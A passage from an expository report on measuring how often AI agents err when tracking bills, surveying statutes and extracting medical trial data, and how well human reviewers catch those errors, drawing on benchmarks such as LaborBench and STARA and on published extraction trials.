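A second tracker offers a cheaper estimate. Suppose it has a recall of 80% and finds 160 of the 200 relevant bills, 144 of which the agent also found. The second tracker has found 144 of the agent's 180 bills, or 80%. If it is equally good at finding the bills that the agent missed, its 160 must be 80% of all the relevant bills, so the total is 200. This is the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

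estimated total = found by A × found by B ÷ found by both = 180 × 160 ÷ 144 = 200

Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to count animals by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) explains that the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same formula for two proofreaders of one text. His argument requires the proofreaders to be independent, a condition that is hard to meet with trackers.

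Suppose 15 of the 200 bills use wording that neither tracker recognises, and that the trackers are independent on the other 185. About 156 bills would then be found by both. The formula gives 180 × 160 ÷ 156, or about 185, which leaves out all 15 unrecognised bills. The agent's recall appears to be 97% when it is 90%. In the extreme case, the second tracker finds only bills that the agent also found, so the estimate is 180 and the agent appears to have missed nothing.

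Two trackers are likely to share blind spots, because they may buy their data from the same supplier, search for the same obvious phrases or use similar language models. Disease registers have a comparable problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the same ones who notify the other registers.

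That review strongly recommends using at least three sources, because two are not enough to measure how far they depend on each other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian comparison of registers, makes the same point about testing independence, and adds that the estimate can also be too high, which happens when a case in one source is less likely to appear in the other. Two trackers that specialise in different subjects could have this effect.

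*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies the method to two filters much like those in a monitoring pipeline. Among 2,000 prediction markets, a keyword filter flagged 49 and a meaning-based filter flagged 56, with 30 in common. The formula, corrected for small samples, gives a total of about 91, with a 95% interval from 78 to 104. The filters found 75 between them, so the estimate implies about 16 more that neither found. The paper treats the result as a diagnostic, not a population total, because the two filters probably tend to find the same markets.

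A tracker's users should interpret the estimate in the same way. If the trackers tend to miss the same bills, the calculated number of omissions is too low, so a high number is more informative than a low one. Both trackers must apply the same definition of relevance. Otherwise, bills that the agent was right to leave out will count as omissions.

Even if the estimate is unreliable, the comparison is useful because the second tracker found 16 relevant bills that the agent had missed, and the organisation can add them.

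### Seeded errors

None of these methods measures the reviewer's detection rate. The invented case assumes a rate of 80%, but a real organisation would see only the 36 false alarms that the reviewer caught. To calculate the rate, it would also need to know about the nine that the reviewer missed.

One solution is for the organisation to plant known errors among the items under review and remove them before publication. Suppose it adds 20 irrelevant bills to the list and the reviewer catches 12. The measured detection rate is 60%, but with only 20 planted errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the reviewer could be missing anywhere from a fifth to nearly two-thirds of errors.

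That uncertainty also affects the estimate of how many errors remain. If the reviewer also caught 36 false alarms that were not seeded, a detection rate of 60% implies that there were 60 and that 24 remain. The ends of the interval give estimates of about 9 and about 64 remaining. With 100 seeds and 60 caught, the interval narrows to between 50% and 70%, but reviewing the seeds at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. A team could spread them over several months if the reviewer and the work stay much the same.

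The choice of seeded errors also affects the result. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in scientific papers to test AI reviewers. Most systems found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, and the weakest missed most of the blatant ones too. The same sampling problem applies to human reviewers. If a person catches 95% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, a test seeded only with obvious errors will measure a 95% catch rate. If half of the agent's real errors are subtle, the true rate is about 63%.

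*Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) describes several ways to make such errors, including changing a number so that it contradicts a figure elsewhere in the paper, and strengthening a claim so that a method that "performs comparably" to earlier ones now "consistently surpasses" them. For a bill record, the equivalents might be a start date that contradicts the act, or a summary that turns a delay into a new duty. The second is close to the mistake in BillTrack50's summary of Colorado's 25B-004. The agent's own past errors are probably the best source of seeds, although they include only errors that somebody noticed.

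Seeds also make errors more common. If 1% of 225 items are wrong, the reviewer would normally meet about two errors, but 20 seeds raise that to about 22. A reviewer who keeps finding mistakes may stay more alert, so the test could overstate the detection rate on an ordinary day.

### What an approval rate can prove

The reviewer in the invented case approves 189 of 225 items, or 84%. A perfect reviewer would approve 80%, and someone who clicked "approve" without looking would approve 100%, so here the approval rate distinguishes good reviewing from bad.

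It stops doing so when the agent is accurate. If only 1% of items are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will approve about 99.2% of items, and will approve every item in roughly one in six batches of 225.

A high approval rate is strong evidence of rubber-stamping only when someone knows from a separate audit what share of the items are wrong. If 20% are wrong and the reviewer approves 99%, the reviewer rejects only 1% and so catches at most 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, of the errors, which amounts to rubber-stamping regardless of how the reviewer worked.

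### When the reviewer shares the agent's mistake

If an agent gets 20% of its reported items wrong and a reviewer misses 20% of errors, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 4% of the items are wrong and get through. This estimate holds if the miss rate comes from a test on the agent's own errors. If it comes from a test on other errors, or from a reviewer who worked from the bill alone, the true figure could be much higher, because the agent's mistake may influence the reviewer.

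Engineers who study human error in nuclear power plants call this dependence. In their field, human reliability analysis, a widely used method called THERP, set out in a handbook from 1983, sorts dependence into five levels. If k is the chance that the second person fails when working independently, and a is the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, the chance that the second person fails after the first has failed is:

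a + (1 − a) × k

The table applies THERP's levels to the 45 false alarms, with k at 20%. THERP was designed for people, so applying it to an AI agent and a reviewer is an analogy.

| Dependence | Value of a | Chance that the reviewer misses an error | False alarms left of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 9 |
| Low | 1/20 | 24% | 11 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 31% | 14 |
| High | 1/2 | 60% | 27 |
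| Complete | 1 | 100% | 45 |

The values of a are conventions. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the values had no documented technical basis and that engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. They estimated a from the errors of students running a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, it ranged from 20% to 100%, and both pairs at 100% were consecutive steps in the same part of the screen. The study shows that a can be measured, but each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, which is too few to settle the value of a for any kind of work, let alone bill review.

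Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace dependence between errors to a shared mindset. People who have misunderstood a situation keep acting on the misunderstanding until new information makes them reconsider. A different crew or a long interval does not guarantee independence. In their example, operators fail to notice that a reactor is losing coolant. Later the pumps begin to malfunction and alarms go off, which makes the operators reassess, so the first failure no longer makes a second more likely.

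A reviewer who reads the agent's summary of a bill and then the agent's reasons for it gets no such alarm, though opening the official text could provide one. On this account, what a reviewer reads matters more than the number of reviewers. A second reviewer who also missed 20% of errors would cut the nine remaining false alarms to about two if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but only to about five if they were highly dependent.

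Whaley and Kelly also warn against assuming that errors are always dependent. If the first error was a slip by someone who understood the situation, a second error is no more likely than usual. A date the agent miscopied may be such a slip, but a plausible misreading of an amending act is more likely to mislead the reviewer too. In a newer method from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, analysts also assess how the first failure changes the circumstances in which the second person acts.

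### When review stops being effective

Reviewers can have plenty of time and still miss most errors, or they can catch nearly all the errors in the work they check but use far too many resources doing it. Evaluating a review therefore takes several tests, and passing one does not make up for failing another.

Time is the simplest limit to test. The number of items multiplied by the minutes a proper check takes must not exceed the minutes available. The invented case needs 1,125 minutes and has 360, so it fails by a factor of more than three. The organisation could allow four days, find more reviewers or cut the queue to 72 items. It should measure how long a proper check takes by timing people who open the official source, because dividing last month's hours by last month's items only shows how fast people went.

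For detection, the organisation first has to decide what share of published items may be wrong. If e is the share of wrong items before review and q is the highest acceptable share afterwards, the reviewer needs a detection rate of at least:

(e − q) ÷ (e × (1 − q))

If 20% of an agent's outputs are wrong before review and the limit is 5% of those that pass, the reviewer must catch at least 79% of the errors. A reviewer who really catches 80% just meets this requirement. If the limit is 2%, the reviewer must catch 92%. Even the 79% requirement is hard to verify with a small number of seeded errors. If a reviewer catches 19 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate starts at 75%, so the reviewer would have to catch all 20 to show that the requirement is met.

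Review is worthwhile when an error would do more harm than the time or money needed to catch it. Suppose a false alarm wastes two minutes for each of 20 colleagues. Preventing it takes 31 minutes of review and saves 40, so the review is barely worthwhile. With ten colleagues, the review would save only 20 minutes, which would not justify it if false alarms were the only errors it caught. But catching a wrong start date that would lead a company to break the law could justify even the $1,250 in the table.

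The same hours might also be better spent looking for bills the agent missed. Reading rejected bills at random would take about 41 hours for each omission found, but using the second tracker would be much faster. If its precision is also 80%, it reports at most 56 bills that the agent did not, 16 of them relevant. Checking those 56 would take under five hours, or about 18 minutes per omission, though the subscription would be an added cost.

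Finally, the organisation should ask how many errors would remain if the reviewer were perfect. In the invented case, 20 omissions would remain. If the organisation can tolerate only ten, no improvement in the reviewer's time, skill or motivation will be enough. A more cautious agent can make this problem worse even though its list looks better to the reviewer. With 98% precision and 80% recall, it would report about 163 bills with only three false alarms, but omit 40 relevant ones. A perfect review would remove only the false alarms, which make up 7% of the errors.

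Lowering the agent's cutoff for relevance has the opposite effect, because more of the errors are then false alarms, which the reviewer can see. Suppose a lower cutoff raises recall to 95% and reduces precision to 50%. The agent now reports 380 bills, half of them false alarms, and omits ten. If the reviewer catches 80% of the false alarms, 38 remain. Together with the ten omissions, that makes 48 errors, up from 29. A company that has to obey every new law might still prefer this version, since it halves the omissions and adds only about 13 hours of review.

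## How often AI systems err when they collect and classify law

Some of the most detailed measurements of how well AI collects state law concern unemployment insurance. Every American state runs its own scheme within a common federal framework, so a question such as whether a state can recover food stamp debts from unemployment benefits must be answered separately for each state. Researchers can check AI answers against about 200 pages of tables comparing the states' laws, which lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months at a time compiling.

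### LaborBench

*AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turned the 2023 edition of those tables into LaborBench, a benchmark of about 3,700 questions, and added 1,272 yes-or-no questions. Many of the added questions ask whether a state has a certain kind of provision. The answer key gives "yes" if the Department's table listed the state and "no" if it did not, so the key is wrong wherever the lawyers overlooked a provision.

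Hariri and Ho tested five language models from 2024, so the scores are out of date. Without access to the statutes, the models averaged 54% accuracy, little better than a coin toss. With retrieval, in which a search program gives the model a few sections of law, the average rose to 66%, and the best combination of search program and model reached 72%.

The study also measured errors in finding the law separately from errors in reading it. In 30 outputs the researchers checked by hand, the search program fetched the right section 93% of the time. The model then cited the right section 73% of the time, and even when it did, about a fifth of its answers were wrong. A reviewer who only confirmed that the citation was real and on the right subject would have approved those wrong answers. In one case, a model reported that Colorado and federal law define an employer by different thresholds, 20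 days and 20 weeks, when both statutes count 20 days, each in a different week.

### How STARA reads a legal code

A subsection of a statute often makes sense only with a definition from another chapter. The Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), from the same Stanford group, supplies that context. *What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, explains that the software splits a legal code into its smallest numbered units and regroups them into pieces of around 1,000 words. Each piece comes with its place in the code, the definitions that apply, the opening words of any sentence it completes, and any later qualification. An optional keyword filter removes pieces that look irrelevant. A language model (Llama 3.3, in the published surveys) then compares each remaining piece with a written set of criteria and gives reasons for its decision. Ordinary retrieval shows a model only the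 few passages that best match the question, so it is unsuitable for listing every federal crime.

Adding context made that list much more accurate. When the model read raw text, only 58% of the sections it reported defined a crime, compared with 98% when it had full context. It found about 99% of known crimes either way. The researchers also checked whether STARA had correctly extracted the prohibited behaviour, its severity and the penalty. It got all three right for 28% of sampled provisions from raw text and 76% with full context. A reviewer would still need to check those fields, because even with full context about one in four records was wrong or incomplete.

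STARA's surveys also found many provisions that people had missed. Earlier researchers had listed 1,469 sections that define federal crimes, and STARA found 99.8% of them plus 514 more. It found 99.5% of the 1,449 sections known to require reports to Congress, plus 5,365 others. In San Francisco, it found all 111 city commissions that officials had documented in the texts it searched, plus 33 more. Two city employees who spent about two hours on part of the same search found 60% and 86% of the 35 known commissions in that part.

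Surani and colleagues estimated precision at 94% to 98% by reading 50 results from each survey. The recall figures are less certain because the earlier list of crimes came from a search for typical phrases, and STARA also filters by keyword. Both could miss a crime with unusual wording, as they acknowledge.

In a now-outdated comparison from early 2025, Google's general research agent found 14% of the known crimes and OpenAI's found 4%. Westlaw's survey tool found 7% and cited 121 provisions that do not exist.

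### Westlaw, Lexis and STARA on 1,647 questions

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) reports a test of STARA and two commercial tools, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. The last three columns of the table convert the results into what a reviewer would face for every 100 provisions that exist according to the Department's tables.

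| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Provisions found | False alarms | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 29 | 13 | 71 |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 87 | 27 | 13 |

A reviewer of Westlaw's results would have to check 182 "yes" answers, half of them wrong, which would take about 15 hours at five minutes each. A perfect reviewer would end up with 91 of the 100 provisions, the best result of the three, but the list saves little work. For example, when asked whether a state offers an alternative way to count a claimant's past wages, Westlaw answered "yes" for 49 states, while the Department listed 38, so the reviewer would still have to check nearly every state.

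Lexis would give the reviewer only 42 answers, which would take three and a half hours to check and are mostly right. This is the more dangerous result, because the list looks good but omits 71 of the 100 provisions. Lexis still scores higher than Westlaw on accuracy, because a correct "no" counts as much as a correct "yes". Accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a tool when the user has to find every relevant law.

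Checking STARA's 114 answers would take about nine and a half hours, and 13 omissions would remain even if the reviewer made no mistakes. Unlike a typical bill tracker, a fifty-state survey shows the reviewer its "no" answers. But to check a "no", the reviewer has to search the state's whole code on the subject, rather than just read the section given with a "yes".

The test conditions differed between tools. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters and Lexis accepts 5,000, so the researchers had to condense the background to each question for Westlaw. When they asked Lexis about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of the 24 answers they compared changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Lexis's recall of 29% comes from the fifty-state mode, so a user who asks about fewer states at a time might do better.

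Afane and colleagues also report that both commercial tools, Westlaw and Lexis, had lower F1 scores than a baseline that answers "yes" to everything. This is doubtful for Westlaw, which scored 64%. The paper gives the baseline's F1 as 73% in the text and 67% in a table, and neither figure fits its other results. Westlaw's and STARA's false alarms imply that only about 40% of the answers in the key were "yes", which would give the baseline an F1 of about 57%. Lexis scored 41%, which is below all three baseline figures.

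### What the government lawyers had missed

In 181 apparent false alarms, STARA found a provision where the Department's tables had none. The researchers read the statutes and concluded that STARA was right in 135 of those cases. California law, for example, lets the state waive repayment of excess benefits when an employer induced the overpayment, but the Department listed only a waiver for financial hardship. In Michigan the lawyers had missed nine provisions across 31 questions. After these corrections, STARA's precision rose from 76% to 94%, its recall from 87% to 89% and its accuracy from 83% to 92%.

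The published rates imply that the original key contained roughly 650 "yes" answers. Counting the 135 additions, about five-sixths of the provisions now known were in the lawyers' original key. The lawyers missed the rest despite having six months, legal training and a fixed list of questions, so an organisation should not assume that its own staff would find everything.

The 92% is hard to compare with the other tools' scores because the researchers, some of whom developed STARA, fully rechecked only STARA's answers. They had a practical reason, since Westlaw had produced 596 apparent false alarms, and they published examples with citations that anyone can look up. They checked all three tools on three questions and found that 3 of Lexis's 8 apparent false alarms and 5 of Westlaw's 47 were real provisions. At those rates, Lexis's precision would rise from 69% to about 81% and Westlaw's from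 50% to about 55%. The samples are small, but they suggest that a full recheck would narrow STARA's lead over Lexis on precision, while Lexis's recall would still be poor.

The recheck could also raise STARA's score but not lower it, because the researchers looked only at answers on which STARA and the Department disagreed. If both had missed a provision, STARA's wrong "no" still counted as correct.

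Many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors concerned expired rules still printed in the code, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. The question did not specify whether expired rules count. Many omissions came from the keyword filter, which removed provisions with unusual wording before the model could read them. STARA missed other provisions because it searched only statutes, and the state had set the rule in a regulation.

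### Sorting bills by topic and filling in fields

A tracker also has to label what it finds. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the titles of congressional bills into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels assigned by people. They varied the instructions and the number of titles per request, from one to 1,000. A little extra explanation usually improved accuracy a lot and more added little, but sometimes adding information lowered accuracy. In more than half of the set-ups, the cautious choice of sending one title at a time was not the most accurate.

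Some of the errors were disagreements about definitions. The models often classified abortion bills under health, while the researchers' codebook puts them under civil rights. A note in the instructions can resolve this disagreement if somebody notices the pattern. But small changes to the instructions sometimes changed accuracy substantially, so an organisation that edits its agent's prompt after measuring the error rate needs to measure it again.

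How well a model fills in a field depends heavily on how much judgement the field needs. In *A Role-Based LLM Framework for Structured Information Extraction from Healthy Food Policies*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3, an older open model, the titles and summaries of 608 local food policies and compared its answers with experts' labels.

| Field | Accuracy with the best instructions |
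|---|---|
| State | 99.5% |
| Year of effect | 99.5% |
| Type of policy (law, executive order and so on) | 89% |
| Legal strategy, exact match | 44% |

The 44% may not be the rate of exact matches on the full set, because it equals the average of two scores for individual strategies, which would otherwise be a coincidence. The two near-perfect scores are limited evidence of accuracy in bill tracking. The titles often contain the state and the year as part of a legal citation, so the model mostly had to copy them, whereas bill tracking can take legal judgement, as in choosing the "effective date" of Colorado's 25B-004.

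A tiny error in handling the text can change the law that a record describes. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026), a test of AI that converts legislative documents into structured files, lists a renumbered section, a struck word left in the text and a citation to the wrong statute as mistakes that matter. These would barely affect a general similarity score, so the evaluation required each marked amendment to match exactly. When it also used the words just before each amendment to check its position, average scores fell by another 0.08 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

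### Errors from outdated documents

A model can read a document correctly and still be wrong because a newer one has replaced it. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this with 312 questions on German statutes. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to a notice to leave. The objection is valid, but until the end of 2024 it would have needed a handwritten signature. Models that relied on their training did badly on amendments made after it ended. They did much better when the software extracted the date of the events and retrieved only the version of the law in force then. Web search helped inconsistently and led models to apply new law to old events.

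AI models often disagree with courts even when they receive the right version of the law. *NitiBench+* (November 2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, gave 13 models the sections that the court had cited. Where the legislature had since repealed a section, the models agreed with the court in 54% of answers when they received the current text and 58% when they received the text in force at the time. Where the law had not changed, agreement was about 61% with either text. The wrong version therefore lowered agreement by a few percentage points, while roughly four in ten answers differed from the court's for other reasons.

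A single outdated document did far more damage when it contradicted something the model already knew. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had reversed, 100 of them in law. They re-asked questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, this time supplying an authentic but outdated document. When four older open models were told to follow the document, it overturned between 17% and 91% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the field. Without that instruction, it still overturned 30% of correct answers for one model and 37% for another. For the newer GPT-5.5, outdated documents overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

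Putting a date on the document barely helped, but explicitly stating when the old rule had stopped applying worked for large models. In a separate test of 50 reversals, one model given this statement switched to the current answer every time and another did so 47 times. An agent that tracks bills therefore needs to know whether an amended version has replaced an introduced bill, as well as the date on the introduced bill.

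*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) shows that AI checkers can miss outdated citations when the source information they are given has gaps. The researchers asked AI checkers to review answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which had been superseded. The checkers saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document. The researchers then added a line from an amendment record from which they had deleted the replacement, so the old standard appeared to be in force. On 24 answers that cited a replaced standard, this addition reduced the number of errors caught from 23 to 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 23 to 9 for GPT-5.5 and from 17 to 9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

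The checker made no comment on most of the errors it missed. When warned that the record was incomplete, these three models again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but they also again raised false alarms about standards that were still valid. These results are for technical standards and may differ for laws. If an organisation gives an AI checker its own database of bill statuses, the checker may do little more than repeat the database, and a human reviewer who sees that the two agree would have no reason to look further.

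A pipeline can also create outdated or incorrect text if it works out the current law by applying each amendment to the old wording. Shah and colleagues cite an earlier test in which language models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Fetching the official consolidated version is safer where the legislature publishes one.

### From settled statutes to daily tracking

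LaborBench asks about laws as they stood in 2023, so the text does not change during the test. A tracker has to process a bill again each time legislators amend it, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. If an agent handles each version of a bill correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong record over the ten versions of 25B-004 is about 18%. A test that scores only the final text would miss a mistake that was on the website for three days while the bill was still being amended.

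Relevant items are also much rarer in tracking than in the benchmark. In the corrected LaborBench results, nearly half of the answers were "yes", and STARA gave a false "yes" to about 5% of the questions whose answer was "no". At the same error rates, in a set of 10,000 bills of which 200 are relevant, the tool would find 178 of the relevant bills and raise about 530 false alarms. Its precision would drop from 94% to about 25% solely because relevant bills are rarer. Precision would probably be higher in practice, because most irrelevant bills are easier to reject than a near miss in unemployment law, but the benchmark results can't be used to calculate the real figure.

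The models in these tests are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026. Newer models probably misread fewer statutes, but they still cannot read a bill that the keyword filter has removed. To measure its own error rates, an organisation would have to follow a sample of live bills from introduction to final status and compare each record with the legislature's official text on the day the record appears.

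## Trials in which AI collects the data and a person verifies it

A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and combines their results. Reviewers choose the studies, then copy the same facts from each one into a table, such as how many people took part, which dose they received and how many recovered. This step, called data extraction, is much like filling in the fields of a bill record. Someone defines the facts in advance, a person or an AI looks for them in a long document, and anyone can check an entry against that document. Some teams work continuously, as a tracker does, and update their reviews as new evidence appears. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* (Gates, Gates and colleagues, 2021) calls these living reviews.

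Medical reviewers have long checked each other's data extraction because people often make mistakes. Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a planned trial. Teams with less time have one person extract the data and another verify it. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson, 2025) cites a study of 87 reviewers who got around 30% of their extractions wrong. An AI with a human verifier therefore only has to be as accurate as human reviewers.

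### Six live reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough comparison. In six systematic reviews already under way, two teams extracted the same facts from the same studies. One team had a person extract the data and a second person verify it, while the other replaced the first person with Claude. The researchers used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old.

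Adjudicators then compared the tables without knowing which team had made which. Gartlehner (2024) explained, when presenting interim results in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, that the first adjudicator compared the entries, checked the original articles, decided which team was wrong and rated how serious the error was. A second adjudicator reviewed every disagreement, and a third settled any differences between the first two. They counted an error as major if it could lead to a wrong conclusion when left uncorrected.

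| Measure | AI plus verifier | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Incorrect extractions | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The 63 studies yielded 9,341 facts, or about 148 each. At these rates, the finished table for an average study contained about 13 errors with AI and 16 without. Around four were major in either case. The AI-assisted team saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

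The two-point lead in accuracy is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. The intervals are about as narrow as they would be if each of the 9,341 facts were a separate test, but one confusing article or careless reader can cause dozens of wrong entries. Accuracy also depended far more on the subject of the review than on the method. In the interim results, the AI-assisted team got 5.5% of entries wrong in a review on preventing mental disorders in children and 13.6% wrong in one on care for bereaved people, compared with 6.5% and 15.4% for the human team. However, the AI-assisted team made slightly more major errors in the bereavement review (3.9% against 3.4%).

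An early version of *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* concluded that a language model can improve accuracy. The journal version calls AI assistance a possibly viable and more efficient alternative. This fits the evidence better, because AI plus a human verifier was about as accurate as two people, and faster.

The true error rates may be higher than 9% and 11%. The adjudicators returned to the articles to settle discrepancies, so if both teams made the same mistake, it could have passed as correct. Some disagreements, however, were not errors. The teams disagreed on 22.8% of entries, but their error rates add up to only 20%, so for at least 2.8% of entries, or about 260, their answers differed and neither was wrong. In Gartlehner's example, one team recorded results for everyone assigned to a treatment and the other only for those who had followed the trial's plan,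 because the instructions were vague about which to use. The "effective date" of a bill can be ambiguous in the same way.

### Where the remaining time goes

In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues timed three ways of extracting data from cancer studies. Claude alone took 4.5 minutes per article, Claude with human verification took 64.5, and people working by hand took about 240. If the 64.5 minutes include Claude's 4.5, verification took 60 minutes, or 93% of the total, and a faster AI would save at most 4.5 minutes per article.

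Those 60 minutes may not have been a full check, because the timing does not show that anyone compared each value with its source. Claude extracted 117,889 data points. If they all came from the 20 test articles, that is nearly 5,900 per article, and a verifier would have had to check one every 0.6 seconds. The count probably includes blank or repeated cells, though, because a person working by hand would have had to enter one every 2.4 seconds, which is also implausible.

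Other studies found smaller savings. Sercombe and colleagues built a customised version of ChatGPT that took 26.6 seconds per study, and human review took another 13 minutes. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a small randomised trial in which five infectious disease specialists completed a form about mpox articles, sometimes with an AI summary. Gates and colleagues used a stopwatch to time three experienced reviewers as they worked with ExaCT, which suggests relevant sentences and predates current language models.

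| Study | Minutes per document by hand | Minutes with AI | Human share of the time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasireddy and colleagues | 240 | 64.5 | 93% |
| Sercombe and colleagues | 36 | 13.4 | 97% |
| Gates and colleagues | 17.3 | 14.3 | Nearly all |
| Ishikane and colleagues | 34.5 | 27.5 | All, including tasks other than checking |
| Gartlehner, interim results | 142 | 95 | Not separated |

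The rows are not directly comparable. Gartlehner's 142 minutes cover two people, while the 17.3 minutes in Gates and colleagues' study cover only the first reviewer. The specialists in Japan also had to assess each article and propose a clinical action, which the AI did not help with. The Japanese trial was too small to rule out chance. The estimated saving was 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3.

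Dividing the review time by the number of fields gives a rough estimate of how long it takes to check each one properly. Sercombe and colleagues' percentages imply about 39 fields per study, so their reviewer spent around 20 seconds on each. With ExaCT, reviewers spent about 41 seconds on each of 21 fields, partly because the tool got only about half of the fields fully right in a typical trial and they had to correct the rest. At those speeds, a bill record with ten fields would take between three and seven minutes to verify. Quorum's customers, who are supposed to review the agent's suggestions "in seconds", could check one field at most.

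### Whether the verifier improved on the AI

To find out what a verifier adds, researchers need three versions of the same table: the AI's output, the verifier's corrected copy, and an answer key that someone made independently. Comparing the first two shows what the verifier changed. The key shows which changes were right and which errors the verifier missed.

Gartlehner and colleagues' main results compare only the finished tables with a key, so they don't show how much the verifiers improved Claude's output. If that output was 85% accurate, the verifiers raised accuracy by six percentage points. If it was already 91% accurate, they corrected no errors or introduced as many as they corrected. An earlier test by Gartlehner's group doesn't resolve this uncertainty. Claude 2 alone got 96.3% of 160 facts right, which is better than the verified result, but the ten articles were well-written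 reports of drug trials, and the facts were probably easier to find.

Kasireddy and colleagues report 98.2% precision and 96.6% recall for Claude alone, measured against human extraction. For the version verified by a person, they report only the time it took, so there is no way to tell whether the extra hour per article improved accuracy. In the Japanese trial, every evaluation was correct with and without AI, so there are no errors to study. Nine correct AI-assisted forms are also weak evidence of safety, because even if 28% of such forms contained an error, nine in a row would be correct about one time in 20.

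*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* provides the best evidence that people correct the AI. Two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks, half of them with suggestions from a model called LEADS. They were 85% accurate with the suggestions and 80% without, and took 83 seconds per task instead of 114. Other people checked LEADS's own output on a subset of articles and found it 66% accurate for study characteristics and 57% for trial results. The two researchers therefore seem to have fixed many of its mistakes, although the 85% also covers two other kinds of fact and the two measurements may have used different articles.

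*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller test, run by the developers of TrialMind, an AI pipeline for medical reviews. Two participants each extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected TrialMind's output for another five. Accuracy was 23.5% higher with AI and the work took 63.4% less time. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the participants were at most 81% accurate by hand, well below the 89% of Gartlehner's human team. This low baseline makes the benefit of AI look larger, and with only ten studies in each condition, a few difficult articles could account for much of the gap.

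TrialMind alone was between 72% and 83% accurate, depending on the cancer treatment. Wang and colleagues sorted 76 of its errors in extracting trial results. Only three were made-up results, which were easy to spot because they had no source attached. Another 36 were wrong values, often because the article described the same thing in several places, for example giving the number of participants for a whole trial and then results for the lung cancer patients alone. In such a case, a verifier who clicked through to the source would find the number there and would have to notice that it described the wrong group.

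The other 37 errors were missing values. Omissions are the most common errors in several of the studies, and verification does not remove them. In Gartlehner and colleagues' finished tables, both teams most often erred by missing a fact that the article contained. In Sercombe and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's most common error was writing "not specified" when the information was there. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, found the same imbalance in three other models, which had high precision but poor recall. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared the AI tool Elicit with human summaries of 20 trials. Elicit contradicted the human summaries in 4.3% of its entries and left out something important in 45.7%.

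To confirm a blank, like a "no" in a fifty-state survey, a verifier has to search the whole document. The LEADS participants said that the AI's suggestions helped them find the relevant passage quickly, and that without AI they spent much of their time reading the entire paper. Skipping that reading probably accounts for the time savings, and it may also be why verifiers fail to catch some missing values.

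A planned trial could separate the AI's work from the verifier's. Its protocol, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, was posted in June 2026 and had no results yet. The trial will make a comparison like Gartlehner's, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and data from 100 trials in children. One person will extract the data and another will verify it, while in a second pair Claude will extract and a person will verify. A blinded adjudicator will judge the entries on which the pairs disagree.

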